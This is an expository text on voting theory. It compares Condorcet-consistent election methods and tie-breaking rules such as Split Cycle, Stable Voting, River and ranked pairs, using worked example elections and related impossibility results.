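The fixed-order rule shows how much neutrality matters. Before the election, we put all possible candidates in a fixed order. We then elect the highest candidate whom nobody lower on the list beats. There is always exactly one winner, because the last candidate has nobody below and so always qualifies, and we elect only the highest candidate who qualifies.

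In Election 1, the order A, B, C, D elects D, because B beats A, C beats B and D beats C. With the order D, C, B, A, A beats D and C but loses to B, so B wins.

The economists Sean Horan and Yves Sprumont introduced this rule as two-stage majoritarian choice. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) extends it to elections with tied pairs. The first stage removes everyone who loses to somebody lower on the list, and the second uses majority voting to choose among those who remain. If no pair is tied, the highest remaining candidate beats all the others and wins, since a loss to any of them would have led to removal in the first stage. With the order D, C, B, A, the first stage leaves B and A, and B wins because B beats A.

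The rule elects the highest candidate on the list whom nobody lower beats, and it is stable. Suppose x wins without y, and x beats y. When y joins, still nobody below x beats x. Each of the original candidates above x still loses to somebody lower on the list, and if y is above x, y loses to x. So x still wins.

It also satisfies the Smith criterion. Suppose the winner x were outside the Smith set. Every member of the Smith set beats x, so they must all be above x on the list. Let s be the lowest of them. Everyone below s is outside the Smith set and so loses to s. Since s is above x and nobody lower beats s, x could not have won. The rule therefore elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so the list affects the result only when there is none.

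The order of the list can decide which candidate wins. In Election 1, ten of the 24 possible orders elect A, eight elect D, four elect B and two elect C. With the ballots abc, bca and cab, the order a, b, c elects b, although the voters treat all three candidates equally.

Using one voter's ballot as the list restores neutrality, because renaming the candidates also renames them on that ballot. But it violates anonymity, because the result depends on whose ballot we use. The chosen voter is still not a dictator. If we choose one of the nine DBAC voters in Election 1, A removes D and C removes B, so A wins, although that voter ranked A third.

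The fixed-order rule can also elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate, which Split Cycle and the Banks set never do. On the ballots abcd, bcda and cdab, the order c, b, d, a elects d even though all three voters prefer c to d. It does so because b beats c, a beats b, and d beats a.

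## Choosing one winner from those left

The fixed-order rule always gives a single winner, but it favours some candidates before anybody votes. The alternative is to let a method leave several winners and then add a step that picks one of them.

### Undefeated candidates and the tie-break winner

Holliday and Pacuit propose Split Cycle as the first of two steps. It finds the undefeated candidates, and anything that narrows them down further is a tie-break. In Election 1, A and D are undefeated. If a tie-break then picks D, A has lost the tie-break but is still undefeated.

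They recommend announcing both results because a candidate who is the only one undefeated can claim a stronger mandate than one who needed a tie-break. On the Govan ballots, Dornan would have the stronger kind of mandate under Split Cycle, while D in Election 1 would have the weaker kind.

Announcing all the undefeated candidates along with the winner also helps because stability for winners and positive involvement hold for the undefeated set, but not for the candidate a tie-break picks from it. If the organisers of Election 1 announce only that D won, A's supporters can object that A beat D and would have won if D had not run. If the organisers also announce that A is undefeated, they concede the point and explain that only one candidate can take office.

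The election website stablevoting.org lists the Split Cycle winners and, if there are several, uses a method called Stable Voting to name a tie-break winner. For Election 1, it would report A and D as undefeated and D as the tie-break winner. According to *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, people have used Stable Voting in hundreds of elections on the site.

An official who takes office after a public tie may find it harder to govern. But hiding the tie would not help much, since anyone with the pairwise results can work it out.

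### Lots, chairs and second elections

A lottery treats all voters and all candidates equally, but leaves the result to chance. How much this matters depends on which candidates are in the draw. In Election 1, an equal draw among the Top Cycle winners gives C a one-in-four chance of winning, although C lost to A by 12 votes and to D by 10. With the Banks set, B has a one-in-three chance. With Split Cycle, only A and D are in the draw.

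A committee can also let its chair decide, or it can choose the most senior candidate. The first option violates anonymity, because the chair's opinion counts for more than anyone else's, and the second violates neutrality.

Another option is a second election among the tied candidates. In Election 1, if all 42 voters return with the same preferences, A beats D by 22 to 20, as the first ballots already showed. A second election gives new information only if voters change their minds or different people turn out. If two voters switched from A to D, the result would reverse. If three candidates are tied in a cycle, a second election can repeat the cycle.

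### Using the same ballots again

We can instead apply the method again to its own winners. With Top Cycle, this never eliminates anyone. The winners form the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. If some winners beat all the other winners, they would form a smaller such group, which is impossible.

Applying Top Cycle to the Banks set does not help either. Miller and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, the Top Cycle of the Banks set is the whole Banks set. If there is also no Condorcet winner, some cycle contains all the Banks winners and nobody else. In Election 1, this cycle is A→D→B→A.

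Applying the Banks set again to its own winners sometimes eliminates a candidate. In Brandt's seven-candidate example, the Banks set is {c, d, e, f}. Among these four, d beats e and f, while e beats only f, so d covers e. The second round leaves c, d and f, who form a cycle, so further rounds change nothing. The theorem also implies that this procedure can never reach a single winner unless there was a Condorcet winner at the start. Without one, no Banks winner beats all the others, so each round leaves at least three.

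Split Cycle, by contrast, chooses A when applied again to {A, D}, because A beats D by 22 to 20. In uniquely weighted elections, repeating Split Cycle always ends with one winner, because each round eliminates at least two candidates when there are three or more, and one when there are two. The weakness of this tie-break is that it counts a win that the first round discarded. D survived its loss to A in the first round because of the path D→B→A. Removing B breaks that path, so D now loses by the same two votes.

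Organisers who start with Top Cycle usually apply a second rule to the Smith set, but that rule can produce another tie. For example, all four candidates in Election 1 are in the Smith set. If we apply instant runoff to them, D has 20 first places, C has 8, and A and B tie for last with 7 each. How we break this tie decides the election, because D eventually wins if we eliminate A first, and A wins if we eliminate B first.

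Minimax, which elects the candidate whose largest loss is smallest, almost never ties in large elections, but it is not independent of clones. Suppose a beats x by 5 votes, x beats y by 3, and y beats a by 1. Minimax elects a. If a is replaced with three clones who beat one another in a cycle by 11, 9 and 7 votes, all five candidates are in the Smith set. But each clone now loses to another clone by at least 7, so minimax elects y.

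For the Banks set, a committee can fix an agenda and apply the shortcut for finding the farsighted winner. This gives a lot of power to the person who writes the agenda, because in Election 1 the winner depends only on which candidate is last on it. Drawing the agenda by lot removes this power, but the choice becomes a lottery with unequal odds, in which A wins half the time and B and D a quarter each.

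### Refinements of Split Cycle

Several methods always choose from among the Split Cycle winners, and choose exactly one if the election is uniquely weighted. We can therefore use any of them as a tie-break that treats voters and candidates equally and involves no randomness. They do not all choose the same winner in Election 1.

Like ranked pairs, River goes through the wins from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already kept. River also skips any win over a candidate who already has a kept win against them. Under both methods, the winner is the candidate with no kept wins against them.

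| Win in Election 1 | Margin | Ranked pairs | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | 12 | kept | kept |
| D→C | 10 | kept | skipped, C already has a loss |
| C→B | 8 | kept | kept |
| D→B | 6 | kept | skipped, B already has a loss |
| B→A | 4 | skipped, completes a cycle | skipped, completes a cycle |
| A→D | 2 | kept | kept |

Both elect A. With m candidates, River always keeps m − 1 wins, so here it keeps three. These wins form a tree with one path from the winner to each other candidate. If B's supporters point out that B beat A by 4, we can reply with the path A→C→B, which has strength 8. Döring and colleagues consider this easy explanation one of River's main advantages. In their example with 14 baseball teams, ranked pairs keeps nearly every win, and the relevant paths are hard to find without a computer.

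Beat Path elects D, whose strongest paths to A, B and C have strengths of 4, 8 and 10, while no path back to D is stronger than 2.

Stable Voting works by removing candidates:

1. If there is only one candidate, elect that candidate.
2. Otherwise, list every pair (x, y) in which x is undefeated under Split Cycle, from the largest margin of x over y to the smallest.
3. Go down the list and elect the first x who would win under Stable Voting if y were not running.

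In Election 1, the list starts with A against C, with a margin of 12. Without C, the others form the cycle A→D→B→A, and D wins because its loss is the smallest. So we move on to D against C, with a margin of 10. D wins without C, so Stable Voting elects D.

Minimax also elects D, whose largest loss is 2, while the largest losses of A, B and C are 4, 8 and 12. Minimax is not a refinement of Split Cycle, because it can elect a candidate who loses to every other candidate. In Election 2, C is the only undefeated candidate, so all the refinements elect C, as does minimax.

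### The price of choosing A or D

A and D both have a claim to win Election 1. A beats D and would win if D weren't running, and D beats C and would win if C weren't running. If only D is elected, D steals the win from A, and if only A is elected, C is a spoiler for D.

Holliday and Pacuit's weaker condition for tie-breaks, stability for winners with tiebreaking, allows either choice, because it only requires the winner to have a claim if any candidate does.

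The condition matters when only one candidate has a claim. An earlier example had the same majority graph as Election 1 but different margins: 12 for D→C, 10 for A→C, 8 for C→B, 6 for B→A, 4 for A→D and 2 for D→B. Split Cycle elects A and D there, but only A has a claim.

| Method | Election 1 | Changed margins |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | A | A |
| River | A | D |
| Beat Path | D | D |
| Stable Voting | D | A |
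| Minimax | D | D |

River elects D because of its extra rule. It keeps D→C and C→B, and it skips A→C because C already has a loss. Without A→C, there is no path from A to B, so River keeps B→A and then has to skip A→D. Ranked pairs keeps A→C, which rules out B→A.

Stable Voting first checks D's win over C, but if C is removed, B wins instead of D because B then has the smallest loss. A's win over C fails for the same reason. The next pair on the list with a positive margin is A against D. A wins if D is removed, so Stable Voting elects A.

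Stable Voting always satisfies the condition. If x has a claim because x would win without y and beats y, then x is undefeated without y, and by stability x is still undefeated when y joins. The pair (x, y) is therefore on the list with a positive margin. The method stops at this pair or an earlier one, so the candidate it elects also has such a claim.

River, Beat Path and minimax violate the condition on the changed margins. Ranked pairs satisfies it there, but violates it in the five-candidate example where it elects c although only a has a claim. Split Cycle also violates the condition, because it leaves D among the winners. This doesn't count against Split Cycle, since the condition is meant for the tie-break.

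Holliday and Pacuit prefer Stable Voting to the other refinements for this reason. But Döring and colleagues note that it violates monotonicity, which means a winner can lose because some voters move that candidate up on their ballots. This cannot happen under ranked pairs, River or Beat Path. River also has the protection against Pareto-dominated candidates described earlier, which the other three methods lack.

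| Method | Stability with tiebreaking | Monotonicity | Unaffected by Pareto-dominated candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | no | yes | no |
| River | no | yes | yes |
| Beat Path | no | yes | no |
| Stable Voting | yes | no | no |

A monotonicity failure is harder to explain to voters than a spoiler, because the extra support itself makes the candidate lose. A committee that uses Stable Voting accepts this in exchange for better protection when new candidates enter the race.

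### Supporters who make their candidate lose

Split Cycle satisfies positive involvement, so new voters who rank a winner first never remove that candidate from the winners. This guarantee can fail when a tie-break is added. Suppose an election has the majority graph of Election 1 and the margins below, and two new voters then submit the ranking DACB.

| Win | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
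| A→C | 20 | 22 |
| D→C | 18 | 20 |
| D→B | 16 | 18 |
| B→A | 14 | 12 |
| C→B | 12 | 14 |
| A→D | 10 | 8 |

At first, D is the only undefeated candidate, so every refinement elects D. The two latecomers, who both rank D first, strengthen the path A→C→B from 12 to 14 and reduce B's win over A to 12. B no longer defeats A, so A and D are both undefeated. Ranked pairs now keeps C→B, skips B→A and keeps A→D, so A wins and D loses because of the latecomers' votes. If the committee uses a lottery instead, those votes reduce D's chance of winning from 100% to 50%.

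Beat Path, River and Stable Voting still elect D after the change, but they violate positive involvement in other elections. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that no method satisfies all of the following conditions:

- It elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one.
- It never elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to everyone else.
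- It satisfies positive involvement.
- It satisfies single-voter resolvability, so one new ballot can make any tied winner the only winner.

The theorem still holds if we replace the last condition with quasi-resoluteness, or allow any fixed number of new ballots instead of one. The Borda count fails the first condition, minimax the second, ranked pairs the third and Split Cycle the fourth.

Top Cycle, the Banks set and Split Cycle all satisfy the first two conditions, and so does any refinement of them. Any tie-break that makes one of them quasi-resolute must therefore violate positive involvement in some election. Breaking ties by a seniority list or the chair's ballot does not avoid this, because the theorem does not assume anonymity or neutrality.

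The proof starts with a candidate y who beats x by more votes than anybody beats y. If these margins are far enough apart, we can add just enough voters who rank x first and y second to make y the Condorcet winner, with y still beating x. If x had been a winner before, positive involvement would require x to remain one, which is impossible because the Condorcet winner must win alone. So x cannot have been a winner.

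Holliday applies the test to a sequence of five elections with candidates a, b, c, d and e. This version of the argument uses quasi-resoluteness:

1. In the first election, with 219 voters, only a and d pass the test. But d is the Condorcet loser, so a wins.
2. Adding 26 voters who rank a first keeps a among the winners, and by quasi-resoluteness a is the only one.
3. We remove seven voters who rank d first. This cannot make d a winner, because putting them back would then leave d a winner in the second election. Only b and d now pass the test, so b wins.
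4. We add voters who rank b first, and b again wins alone.
5. We remove another seven voters who rank d first. As before, d cannot become a winner. But d is now the only candidate who passes the test, so nobody can win.

Holliday's earlier theorem, in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*, needs only four candidates but applies only to methods that use just the order of the margins. Nobody knows whether the four conditions are compatible for four-candidate elections without this restriction.

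Lotteries can also hurt a candidate who gains a supporter. Under any lottery that always elects the Condorcet winner and never elects the Condorcet loser, adding a voter who ranks a candidate first sometimes eliminates that candidate's chance of winning or makes a certain win uncertain. An equal draw among the Split Cycle winners has only the second, milder problem, as with D above.

### When margins are equal

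The refinements guarantee a single winner only if all the margins are different. Suppose just one of the two latecomers votes. B→A and C→B then both have a margin of 13, and the winner under ranked pairs depends on which one the method considers first. D wins if it starts with B→A, and A wins if it starts with C→B.

Ordering equal wins by a fixed list of candidates violates neutrality, and ordering them by one voter's ballot violates anonymity. Döring and colleagues point out that any deterministic way of ordering equal wins violates neutrality or anonymity. Drawing the order at random violates neither, but makes the winner depend on chance.

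Parallel-universe tiebreaking tries every order of the equal wins and elects everyone who wins under at least one order. In the example, it elects A and D. On the ballots abc, bca and cab, the three wins can come in six orders, and ranked pairs elects each candidate under two of them. All three therefore tie, as symmetry requires, and only a lottery or a rule that treats candidates or voters unequally can choose among them.

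Checking every order can take a long time. If k wins have the same margin, there are k! ways to order them. With six candidates and all 15 wins equal, that is about 1.3 trillion orders. For ranked pairs, there is probably no shortcut that works in every case. Deciding whether a given candidate wins under some order is NP-complete, according to a 2012 result by Markus Brill and Felix Fischer cited in *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025).

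For River, there is an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the number of candidates. It relies on River's rule that each candidate can have at most one kept loss. Suppose two candidates each beat y by 10, and neither win can complete a cycle. River keeps whichever win comes first, so y has a kept loss under every order, and we can ignore all smaller wins over y. The algorithm goes through the wins once, from largest to smallest, and records whether each candidate has a kept loss under every order, some orders or none. The winners are the candidates who have no kept loss under at least one order, and we can construct such an order for each of them.

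Ranked pairs can keep many losses for the same candidate, so this approach does not work for it. *Conquering the Multiverse* gives an earlier solution for River that tests one candidate at a time. It builds a tree of strongest paths from the candidate, gives the wins in this tree priority over other wins of equal size, and runs River once. If the candidate does not win with this order, no other order makes them win.

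Equal margins do not always affect the result. In the example with 14 baseball teams, three of River's choices depend on how it orders equal wins, but the same team wins regardless. With few candidates or few equal margins, an organiser can try every order, whichever method they use.

### Rules that are easier to explain

To explain Stable Voting to voters, we first have to explain Split Cycle. Holliday and Pacuit also defined Simple Stable Voting, which lists all pairs of candidates (x, y) without requiring x to be undefeated. We go down the list from the largest margin of x over y and elect the first x who would win if y were removed. In Election 1, this also elects D. They conjectured that if all the margins are different, the winner is always undefeated under Split Cycle, which would make the two versions equivalent.

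*Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles* proves that, when no two margins are equal, Simple Stable Voting always elects a candidate who is undefeated under Split Cycle if there are at most six candidates. It disproves this for seven or more. Seven candidates allow about 2 × 10²² essentially different arrangements of the margins, too many to check individually, but a SAT solver found a counterexample in 73 seconds. In it, b, c and d are undefeated, but Simple Stable Voting elects a, whom b defeats. Every seven-candidate counterexample has more than one undefeated candidate, but in one with eight candidates, Simple Stable Voting elects someone other than the only undefeated candidate.

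With up to six candidates and no equal margins, organisers can explain the simple version to voters but compute the winner with the original version, which is usually faster. With more candidates, they should keep the requirement that the winner be undefeated.

*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) studies an even simpler rule for elections with four or five finalists. It elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins. If several candidates tie, it elects the one among them with the smallest loss. The rule is meant for elections like Alaska's, where an earlier round selects four candidates for a general election with ranked ballots.

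With four candidates and no ties, Holliday's rule is clear because a candidate with the most wins has at most one loss. With five, every candidate may have two wins and two losses. Suppose one candidate loses by 6 and by 2, another loses by 4 and by 4, and everyone else has larger losses. Holliday's rule elects the first, because reversing the two-vote loss would give that candidate more wins than anyone else. Minimax would elect the second.

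Holliday proves that this rule is the only margin-based method that satisfies five conditions when there are up to four candidates and all the margins are different. One condition is quasi-resoluteness. Another prevents x from winning if some y beats x and also beats every candidate x beats, by margins at least as large as x's. Holliday considers this the least convincing of the five, because it applies no matter how small x's losses are.

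In Election 1, A and D have two wins each, and the rule elects D because D has the smaller loss. It also elects D in Election 2, where D loses to A by 8 and A loses to B by 10. Split Cycle elects only C in Election 2, so the rule can elect a candidate who is not a Split Cycle winner. A candidate with the most wins is always uncovered, because a candidate who covers another has more wins. When there are six or fewer candidates and no tied pairs, the uncovered set is the same as the Banks set, so the rule elects only Banks winners. It is a natural way to choose among them for someone who prefers to ignore most of the margins.

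The rule never allows spoilers, but it does allow stealers, such as D in Election 1. It also violates positive involvement, even with four candidates, because adding voters who rank the winner first can make that candidate lose. In the majority graph of Election 1 with margins of 26 for D→C, 24 for A→C, 22 for B→A, 20 for A→D, 4 for D→B and 2 for C→B, A and D have the most wins, and D wins because its loss is smaller. If three more voters submit DBAC, B beats C by 1, so A, B and D have two wins each. B then wins because it loses to D by only 7, while D loses to A by 17 and A loses to B by 25.

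If two finalists tie each other, Holliday suggests giving each half a win. If several candidates have equally many wins and equally small losses, we can compare their second-smallest losses, and so on. If that also fails, he suggests choosing at random.
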